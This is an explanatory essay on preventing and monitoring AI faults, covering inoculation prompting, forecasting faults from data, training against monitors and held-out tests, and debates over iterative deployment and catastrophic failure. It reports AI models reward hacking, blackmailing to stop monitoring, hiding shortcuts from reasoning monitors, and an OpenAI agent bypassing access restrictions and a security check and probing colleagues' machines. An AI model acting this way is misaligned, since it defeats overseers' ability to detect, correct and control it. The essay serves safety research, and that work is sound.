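The method probably works because training changes a model most when the example answer is one it was unlikely to give. Suppose the model would confirm the user's solution 20% of the time without the instruction. An example of confirmation then pushes the model in proportion to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the push is only 0.05, or one-sixteenth as strong. Because the model can already produce the answer by following the instruction, training puts little pressure on it to become more agreeable in general, though it can still learn the maths.

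Wichers and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. In four of the five cases they examined, instructions that provoked more of the fault before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. A developer can therefore try several instructions on the untrained model and keep those that provoke the most bad behaviour.

Most of the instructions that presented the user as correct reduced sycophancy, both on the maths task and on other tasks. They usually lowered accuracy slightly on the maths task but raised it on a related one. The researchers also compared inoculation with a kind of patch, training the model normally and afterwards warning it in the prompt that the user might be wrong. Even the best of the seven one-line warnings they tried reduced sycophancy only slightly, much less than a one-line instruction during training.

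Small changes in the wording of the training instruction can affect how well it works. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that instructions mentioning "malice" blocked the effects of insecure code almost completely, while those mentioning only "evil" worked somewhat less well. The fault can also return when a later prompt resembles the training instruction, as it did for Dubiński and colleagues and in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026).

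### Inoculation against the effects of cheating

The experiments with maths problems used fixed examples, but developers also train models by reinforcement learning, where a model can learn faulty behaviour without being shown it. One common fault is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Models that learn to cheat this way can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) compared two ways to stop reward hacking from leading to this wider misbehaviour.

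Researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests contained wrong answers, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and the system prompt hinted at both. The researchers then scored each trained model for wider misbehaviour by averaging ten measures, including how often it used blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and how often it framed a colleague for breaking the law.

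Without any countermeasure, models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 for wider misbehaviour, clearly higher than models that did not. In the inoculated runs, the system prompt included the words "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". These models still learned to cheat, but their scores for wider misbehaviour were very similar to those of models that never had. To stop the cheating itself, the developer would have to correct the tests. Models trained on a corrected version of the problems did not show the increase in wider misbehaviour.

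Jose and Stastny also tried explaining the idea to the model in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents describing reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in training tasks, trained the model on them, and then ran the same reinforcement learning without an inoculating instruction. Before the reinforcement learning, the documents seemed to work. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, and even its best run was worse than the worst run without the documents.

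Documents of this kind can influence later training in some cases. When Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents to link reward hacking with a particular style of moral reasoning, models that learned to cheat adopted that style. They suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns in pretraining. This is plausible, but they tested only one model on one set of problems, with four or five runs for each condition, and their documents contained far less text than pretraining uses. They also mention that other researchers tried to reproduce the benefit of inoculation in different models and found no measurable effect.

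This failure shows that developers can misjudge whether prevention has worked. Jose and Stastny's checks covered direct questions, related tasks, hostile prompts and the model's opinion of its own work, which is more than many developers would do for a single behaviour. A developer relying on those checks would have concluded that the documents worked, because the harm appeared only after further training, which developers do routinely.

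### Predicting faults before training

All these methods require the developer to name the fault in advance. OpenAI could have done so for sycophancy, which its staff had discussed before April 2025, but hardly anyone would have anticipated the goblins. If developers could predict faults from the training data, prevention would depend less on which faults they happened to think of.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of such predictions, with more than 5,000 questions about whether training a particular model on a particular dataset will significantly increase a particular fault. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults, including sycophancy and deception. To find the correct answers, the researchers trained the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions about each fault. In one of these, a user calls it "bold and smart" to put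 all their savings into high-risk investments, and the sycophantic option is to agree enthusiastically.

When the researchers simply asked leading AI models for a prediction, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51%, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers' own forecaster did better by splitting the problem into parts. One AI model inspects the dataset, and another rates how consistently the data push towards the fault and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the fault usually arises and how often the untrained model already shows it.

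This forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on the same kind of balanced set. Given one case where a fault arose and one where it did not, it rated the first as riskier about 80% of the time. The test was fairly demanding because it used datasets the forecaster had not seen and models more capable than those in its training data.

In practice, most of its warnings could still be wrong. Faults arose in only about 22% of the test cases. If the forecaster is right 69.7% of the time both when a fault arises and when it does not, the share of its warnings that are correct is

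0.22 × 0.697 / (0.22 × 0.697 + 0.78 × 0.303) ≈ 39%.

This is a milder form of the problem that monitors have with rare failures. False alarms also do less harm here, because the developer only has to inspect or replace a dataset that no user has encountered. A warning that is right two times in five is well worth having for a company about to start an expensive training run.

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real collection of training conversations. In all four models they tried, this filtering led to the smallest or joint-smallest increase in misbehaviour on their multiple-choice questions. But the results were mixed compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples.

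An AI auditor then held longer conversations with copies of GPT-4.1 trained on each version of the data. The misbehaviour score rose by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering and by 0.13 with no filtering, a difference small enough to be chance. So for now, the forecasts are more useful for deciding which datasets to examine than for cleaning them automatically.

The forecaster would probably not have predicted GPT-4o's flattery, because it works from example answers in datasets of about 1,000 items, and the most likely cause of the flattery was the weight OpenAI gave to a reward. It also predicts only faults on a list, so someone still has to think of each fault beforehand, though they no longer have to guess which data will cause it.

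### Models that stop accepting corrections

Preventive training can also go too far. Some users found GPT-5 too cold after OpenAI trained it to be less sycophantic, though coldness is a less serious fault in a chatbot than ignoring new information.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how four small open models respond to pressure and to new evidence. In one condition, the model had answered correctly and the user insisted on a wrong answer without giving a reason, so a good model should keep its answer. In the other, the model had answered wrongly and the user supplied a reference note with the relevant facts, so a good model should change its answer.

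The researchers used preference training to teach the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 32.9 points less often after this training. But it also became 49 to 54 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given good evidence, so the training did more harm than good on these questions.

After training on both behaviours together, Llama gave way 26.4 points less often on the same questions and became slightly better at using evidence. Across all the models and datasets, however, both behaviours improved in only nine of 16 cases. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both kinds of change, which may be why training has trouble separating them.

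Training Qwen3-8B to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four datasets. Before training, it gave way only 17% of the time, much less than the other three models. A developer that adds preventive training as a precaution can therefore make a good model worse, and needs to test for the fault before training as well as after.

The trade-off is worse for some methods than for others. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) describes a method that trains models to reason about what the user says. In a test on 1,000 questions that the models had first answered wrongly, a user tentatively suggested the right answer. The trained models accepted between 65% and 80% of these corrections and still resisted sycophancy well. This is encouraging, although they still rejected at least a fifth of the valid corrections.

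## What happens when monitoring results are used in training?

Most preventive methods work only after the developer has identified a fault, often through monitoring, so monitoring results tend to be used in training. This makes the results more valuable, because a failure found in one version can help prevent the same failure in the next. But if training penalises a model whenever a monitor flags it, the model may learn to avoid being flagged without changing the behaviour, and the monitor can then no longer detect the fault.

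### From an incident to the next release

Suppose a monitor finds 1,000 conversations in which a chatbot praised a hopeless business plan. After rolling back the model, the developer can turn these conversations into a regression test. The developer can also write frank answers to the same prompts and train the model on them. Another option is to use the monitor to score answers during reinforcement learning and subtract points for flattery. OpenAI used a sycophancy score in roughly this way when it trained GPT-5. The developer then tests the retrained model, releases it to a few users and starts monitoring again.

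The developer relies on the monitor to find faults to train against. Without that training, the monitor would keep finding the same faults. OpenAI says it monitors GPT-6 Astra partly because the results show where the model's alignment needs work.

Using monitoring results in training doesn't fully replace training that prevents failures, because the developer changes the training each time. It also prevents only repeat failures, so it doesn't help people who got bad advice before the rollback.

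### OpenAI's paused long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the whole process, from monitoring to training, for one internal model. The model was designed to work alone for very long periods. In May 2026, OpenAI had announced that it had used the model to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI monitored the model during limited internal use. Earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user when a restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way around the restriction.

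In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better way to reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model instead followed the contest's rules for submitting work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, then uploaded its work.

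OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it and used the idea. Six successive record entries cite the submission, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced while another company was testing the model on the contest. This did little harm, and the contest arguably benefited. But pausing the model could not make the idea private again, and the same would have been true if the upload had contained a trade secret.

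In another task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to obtain them. A security check stopped its first attempt. The model then bypassed the check and wrote openly in its reasoning and comments to the user that it was doing so.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, probably because they suited models that work for shorter periods. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It found that improving a model's results on these tests also led to safer behaviour in real use. This is the main evidence that using the incidents this way worked, though OpenAI gives no figures.

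OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. It trained the model to remember them better, and the model then behaved well for longer. This is ordinary preventive training, and OpenAI might not have known to do it without the incidents.

The company added a monitor that reviews the whole task as it develops, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something harmful. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. Users can also see more of what the model has done.

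OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

The replay is fairly weak evidence. OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these incidents, so it was testing them on failures it had already studied. The model also did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the situations exactly. And OpenAI decided for itself what counted as low severity. One missed case was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good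 reason to enter other OpenAI employees' machines, and failed. An outside reviewer might have rated these cases more serious.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July 2026, the same day it found evidence connecting its agents with the Hugging Face break-in. A company can use monitoring results in training for one part of its work and still have a similar failure in another.

### When a model learns to avoid the flag

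Suppose the monitor for business plans recognises flattery unless the answer contains a token warning, such as "every business has risks". Of 1,000 flattering answers, 900 have no such warning, and the monitor flags them. The developer penalises the flags. After training, half of those 900 answers have become frank, and the other half are as flattering as before but include a token warning. The chatbot now gives

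450 + 100 = 550

flattering answers, and the monitor flags none of them. Training has cut flattery by 45%, which is useful, but the developer's figures show a cut of 100%.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with penalties for answers that a monitor flagged as cheating. In their main experiments, the model solved programming problems but could cheat by replacing the function that tested its solution. The monitor was either a much larger language model that read the answer or a probe, a small program that looks for signs of cheating in the model's activations. They ran each experiment ten times, and with either monitor the model still learned to cheat in most runs.

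With the larger model as judge, cheating answers began to look more legitimate. Of these answers, 29% included a block of explanation after the code and 21% printed neatly labelled test cases, compared with 5% for each when there was no monitor. The judge missed such answers slightly more often, but the correlations were tiny (about −0.03), so these features explain only a little of how the model evaded the judge.

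When trained against the probe, the model first moved towards kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later its activations changed, so the probe gave the same text a lower score. The second change is more worrying because it could also mislead other tools that read activations, and because nobody would notice it by reading the answers.

The researchers also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these worked as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training, because a model can't learn to exploit random mistakes. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned less on average than an honest attempt (about 0.8 points versus about 1.25). A real monitor tends to repeat the same mistakes, and the model can learn to exploit them during training. The monitor's accuracy before training is therefore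 a poor guide to how well it will work when used to penalize cheating.

One experiment resembled the loop from incident to retraining particularly closely. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three earlier runs, then used it as a penalty in training. When they repeated those three runs, the model never took up cheating. The probe also kept cheating low in seven new runs, but the model's activations shifted as much as with the ordinary probe. A developer that trains a monitor on last month's incidents could likewise see good behaviour for now while the monitor becomes less reliable.

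Better training design helps. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, and including easier problems reduced cheating, presumably because honest attempts succeeded more often. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed more cheating but also taught more evasion. Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to a medical chatbot that earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and half a point for agreeing with a patient who was wrong. They also applied them to a biography-writing model that could earn points by inventing facts. Some of the improved designs returned the bad behaviour to its level before training. This is encouraging for sycophancy, although the model was small and did not write out its reasoning.

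A developer who penalises a model based on a monitor's output can't use that same monitor to check whether the penalty worked. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), which also trains models against monitors on coding tasks, makes this point in its title.

### Google's accidental penalty

Penalties are riskier when they apply to a model's chain of thought. Models often write there what they are about to do, as OpenAI's long-running model did, so monitors can find plans that are not visible in the final answer. Mowshowitz's commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) quotes an early warning from OpenAI that penalising such reasoning does not remove all misbehaviour and "can cause a model to hide its intent".

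Google has since described a case in which this seems to have happened. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

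The model was also taking more shortcuts. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), features suggesting a shortcut became 26% more common in the model's solutions. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

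In a comparable run after Google removed the grader's access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The affected run was small and not part of any production model. At the end of that run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it remained useful for monitoring, though much less than at the start.

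### OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning

OpenAI made a similar mistake with models it released. In 2026 it disclosed that some of the AI graders that score a model's work during reinforcement learning had been able to read the model's reasoning. It found these cases by building a system to detect them and using it to search past training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

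*A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assesses OpenAI's findings. Redwood read a draft of OpenAI's report before publication, and OpenAI revised it in response to some of Redwood's criticisms. According to the review, Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

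OpenAI found no measurable damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. OpenAI's score for how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour in a model, introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on this score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. In experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI examined did not change substantially, although all but one of the experiments affected more training samples than the accident had in any released model.

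Redwood mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern it would otherwise have had about releasing these models. Its remaining concern was about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score each time. That would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or 15 in a million. Commercial training is so extensive that even this might teach the model to stop mentioning it, and OpenAI's score might not change at all. Redwood thought it unlikely, at around 3%, that the mistake had led the models to suppress this or something similarly worrying. It also noted that the public evidence would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of choosing favourable results.

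Preventing such accidents would not be enough to keep reasoning informative. Redwood points out that training on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, and that new models learn partly from the outputs of older ones, so they may inherit the problem. A faulty reward can have a similar effect. In experiments reported in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned to score highly while doing the real task badly, and a monitor flagged only 18% of the attempts in which they did this.

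OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Better base models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes. OpenAI has already judged GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

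### Keeping some tests out of training

The usual proposal is to train on some measures of bad behaviour and keep others only for checking the result. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose only 10% of a developer's training methods produce a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. However, a small change is enough to make a bad model pass.

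If the developer penalises failures of the test during training, the bad models will probably learn to pass, and a model that passes still has only about a 10% chance of being good. If the developer uses the test only at the end, and discards every model that fails, the chance is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Unlike training on monitoring results, discarding a model doesn't teach the next one how to pass. OpenAI made this kind of decision when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

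This approach is expensive. In the example, only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train between five and six models on average to get one that does. It also depends on having a good test and some good methods. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of methods work and good models are only twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being good. If all the methods share the same flaw, trying another one won't help.

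*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that training on a test can still be the better choice, because it may make good models more common. The relation is

odds after passing = odds before × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models).

In the example, if the test is kept out of training, passing it raises the chance that a model is good from 10% to 50%. Suppose instead that training on the test makes every model pass, so the test becomes useless, but also raises the share of good models from 10% to 60%. The developer is then better off than with the 50% chance. Whether training on a real test would help this much depends on the fault and on how easily a model can fake the right answer. The reply also recommends using failed tests to learn which training methods are bad and abandoning them, which seems better than drawing another model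 at random.

Training against a monitor can also make both good models and hidden faults more common. *When should we train against a scheming monitor* shows this for models that deliberately conceal their aims. Suppose 80% of possible models are good, 15% have a fault that the monitor can detect and 5% have one that it can't. If training removes only the detectable group, good models rise from 80% to about 94% (80/85), and hidden faults rise from 5% to about 6%. When the fault is flattery, the increase in good models clearly outweighs the increase in hidden faults.

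Keeping a test out of training is difficult. The accidents at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all gave a grader reasoning that it was not supposed to score. Even a monitor that is never used in training can become less accurate. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports experiments in which training against a language model monitor sometimes made a separate deception probe less accurate, and the reverse also happened. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that training on trap situations, or on examples that resemble them, may teach a model to recognise tests.

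The other drawback of holding back known failures for testing is that the model doesn't learn from them. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 flattering conversations are about business plans and 300 are about essays. If the developer trains on the first group and tests on the second, it can find out whether the model has become franker in general or only about business plans. If the model still flatters essay writers, they have received bad advice that the developer had the data to prevent. The developer can then train on the essay conversations too, but it will need new conversations, perhaps about diets, for the next test.

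*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* supports dividing measures in this way, and tentatively suggests that training against monitors may be safe if they are strong and varied enough. Dividing the data does little harm for a common fault such as flattery, because users supply new examples every day. It is a much bigger problem for rare failures. If Anthropic trained on three of the four Claude break-ins and kept the fourth for testing, it would have very little data for training and almost none for testing.

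A developer can get more out of a few incidents by building simulations around them, as Anthropic did. It can also use an incident to improve the monitor without changing the model. OpenAI tests its monitors partly on recorded incidents, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A developer can also train against the cause of a failure instead of the monitor's flag. When OpenAI taught its long-running model to remember instructions, it rewarded a useful skill, which created less incentive to hide anything from a monitor.

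## Does the answer change when one failure could be catastrophic?

A developer can train on an incident only after it has happened. That is usually acceptable when the fault is flattery, but not when the incident is a pandemic engineered with a model's help or a group of agents that nobody can shut down. A rollback comes too late for failures like these, so training has to make them extremely rare and monitoring has to stop the remaining ones before they do harm. The main dispute is whether developers learn enough from releasing today's models to prevent such a failure in later ones.

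### The case for learning from release

OpenAI releases a series of gradually more capable models and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer, an approach it calls iterative deployment. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains the reasoning. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little about it from smaller releases and should treat every system with more caution than its abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of smaller steps, which would let developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

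OpenAI's experience partly supports this. Nobody predicted the goblins, and no test had revealed how persistently the long-running model would work around restrictions. The company found both faults while the models were in use and the damage was still small. After the second fault, OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour and that the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". It had limited that model to internal use, so it could pause access before any customer had it.

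The policy does not commit OpenAI to releasing every model. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that a model's risks may one day outweigh its benefits. In that case, OpenAI might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed without releasing the model itself.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the document for still subtly favouring the release of a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, agreed that releasing models was helpful on balance at the time, but thought OpenAI's reasons were mainly commercial. On this view, iterative deployment is a good policy only if the developer also uses it to decide when to stop. Releasing a model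 to resolve doubts about it makes little sense if nobody can undo the release.

The case for release also depends on each step in ability being small. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They expect no large jumps in general ability as long as computing power and research effort increase gradually, so they can test their safety methods on models only slightly weaker than the next ones.

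But small steps can follow one another quickly. Shah and colleagues think that if AI systems take over much of AI research, progress could speed up until developers have very little time to notice a problem and react. OpenAI took months to trace the goblins, and by then it had begun training another model with the same habit. Shah and colleagues also don't rely on learning from releases for the most severe harms, because developers can't wait to see such harms before deciding how to prevent them.

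### How the loop can break

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that this usually works, and thinks humanity will probably survive if it works for AI. He therefore argues that safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is a reasonable argument about where to direct effort, but it doesn't show how likely those cases are.

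Monitoring and rollback can fail because nobody sees the fault. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors and make the program hide the rest, so the dashboard improves while customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks training on human approval works similarly, because it rewards a model for mistakes that people overlook. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning had this effect on a small scale.

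Training for human approval doesn't always hide faults, though. It probably contributed to ChatGPT's conspicuous flattery in April 2025. The milder flattery of the restored version fits Wentworth's account better.

Testing also fails when nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator for the home. The generator works, and its owner puts the plans online. People later discover that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have explained this if anyone had asked, but running the generator would never have revealed the danger. Withdrawing the model at that point would not remove the plans from anyone's computer.

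Other faults take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its harm to people became clear only after decades of widespread use. A fault can also spread too fast if a model's abilities increase so suddenly that the first version has to be right. Or a model may deliberately behave well while people are watching, so its behaviour in tests and early releases doesn't reveal the fault.

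Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) focuses on failures that allow no second attempt. ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. One of Yudkowsky's examples is Viking 1, a probe that had worked on the surface of Mars for six years. Its engineers had built it to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent one to help its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the probe could receive no further updates. The engineers never regained contact.

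A rollback similarly requires the developer to control the computers, have reliable logs and be able to stop the model. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own clusters, which is uncomfortably close to the systems a rollback needs. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the Viking error was made on Earth and that more careful work could have caught it. That may well be true, but it is a reason to prevent errors rather than rely on fixing them later.

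Yudkowsky also argues that gradual change does not guarantee time to correct a mistake. His example is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France spent years building against a German invasion. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest faster than French commanders had thought possible. Its units crossed the border one after another, but this gave France too little time to rebuild the line. Several readers disputed the military history, but the point about speed doesn't depend on the details.

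Yudkowsky does not deny that developers can learn from small failures, but the lessons come from models too weak to cause a catastrophe and have to hold for models strong enough to cause one. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to testing a future dictator. You could first put a colleague in charge of a town, but someone the townspeople can still throw out has different options from someone who commands an army. Simulations have the same problem, because a model that a fake opportunity can fool is less capable than one that would recognise a real one.

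In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, a reader quotes several researchers who had replied to earlier versions of this argument. Paul Christiano expects people to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks points out that models may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Joe Carlsmith says developers might catch an AI system trying to take control, and that they could learn from the attempt.

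Both sides therefore expect developers to learn from small failures, but they disagree about how much of what developers learn will still apply to far more capable models. No experiment has settled this. A 2025 Lawfare review of the book called its central thesis unproven, partly because so much depends on what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

Yudkowsky's argument also applies to preventive training, because developers test their training methods on the same weak models. If the lessons do not carry over to stronger models, better training will fail along with better monitoring. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to halt the development of more advanced AI rather than improve either one. Someone convinced by their argument has little reason to trust monitoring and rollback, but not much more reason to trust training.

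### Whether people act on warnings

The usual reply is that smaller incidents will probably come before a catastrophe. Less capable models will cause them, limited releases will keep them contained, and developers will respond. Events in the summer of 2026 offer some support, because a serious but not catastrophic incident changed how a leading developer trains its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and in August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

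Yudkowsky and Soares think people seldom use warnings this well. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), another supplement to their book, contrasts AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers who understood every component traced the probable causes to details such as worn insulation on a wire and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong. Their example is sycophancy, which was still a problem in August 2025 after months of attention.

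This was somewhat too pessimistic. OpenAI traced the goblins to a particular reward, and Anthropic has examined the Claude break-ins almost step by step. But Anthropic found no single cause in training, and nobody can yet identify the faulty part of a model the way an investigator can identify a worn wire.

A warning can also be too ambiguous to change anyone's mind. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a 2025 post by the campaigner Holly Elmore, quotes the writer Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". People can disagree about whether the same failure is a warning or an "easily patched minor bug". A quick rollback may encourage the second view, because a fault that disappears within a day looks minor. Elmore rejects the hope that small disasters will win support for safety measures, and finds it awful to hope for any disaster.

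*Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes the conditions a warning must meet to work, including that the event is likely to happen and that it happens early enough for people to respond. After considering AI-caused pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, it concludes that it is quite plausible that no warning will produce an adequate response. Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID-19 as a precedent. Millions died and experts could not rule out a laboratory leak, yet governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

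OpenAI responded to the break-in, but it had let the test continue after an alert two weeks earlier. That suggests developers act more readily on harm than on signs of harm. This is tolerable if the first real harm is a break-in at another company, but if it is a pandemic, the developer has to act on the alert.

### Ten failures in 100 million

Some invented numbers show why rare, severe failures put so much pressure on both training and monitoring. Suppose agents have 100 million occasions on which they could cause a severe failure, they cause one on every millionth occasion, and a monitor stops 90% of these failures in time. The number that get through is

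100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 0.1 = 10.

If the failure is a rude email, ten in 100 million is excellent. If it is a pandemic, one is far too many. Now suppose better training cuts the failure rate a thousandfold, to one in a billion, and the monitor stays the same:

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 × 0.1 = 0.01.

This is about a 1% chance of a single failure. To get the same result by monitoring alone, the developer would need a monitor that stops 99.99% of the original 100 failures:

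100 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

The two routes are mathematically equivalent, since each makes one of the factors a thousand times smaller. The developer could also combine them, such as by cutting the failure rate a hundredfold and using a monitor that stops 99%. The choice depends on which improvements developers can actually make.

In OpenAI's current system, small detectors inspect a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this already adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A more sensitive monitor would also interrupt more legitimate work.

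A thousandfold improvement from training is also a long way off. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about half as many serious flags as its predecessor. Cutting the rate a thousandfold would take about ten such halvings. OpenAI has reported a cut of more than a hundredfold in one test, but that came from adding the production system prompt and tools.

The developer also could not easily prove that it had succeeded. By the 3/n rule, a monitor would have to stop about 30,000 failures in a row to show that it misses no more than one in 10,000. In this example, 100 million occasions produce only 100 failures. Showing that training has reduced the failure rate to one in a billion would take about three billion trials without a failure. Developers therefore have to use artificial tests that provoke failures more often, which measure how well training and monitoring deal with the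 failures somebody has imagined.

### When training and monitoring miss the same faults

The figure of 0.01 assumes that the monitor is just as good at stopping the failures that remain after training, but it may be much worse. Suppose the monitor misses ten of the original 100 failures because they look like ordinary work. If the developer trains only on failures the monitor flagged, and training removes all 90 of those, the same ten still get through. The developer's own figures would look excellent because the monitor would no longer catch any failures.

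Even a small overlap can cancel most of the benefit. Suppose only one of the 100 failures escapes both training and monitoring, and both work as well as before on the other 99. The number that get through is then

1 + 99 × 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 1.01,

which is about 100 times as many as without the overlap. Once training is this good, finding the faults that both safeguards miss helps far more than improving either one on the faults it already catches.

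*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together in one of every 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten is no safer than using one.

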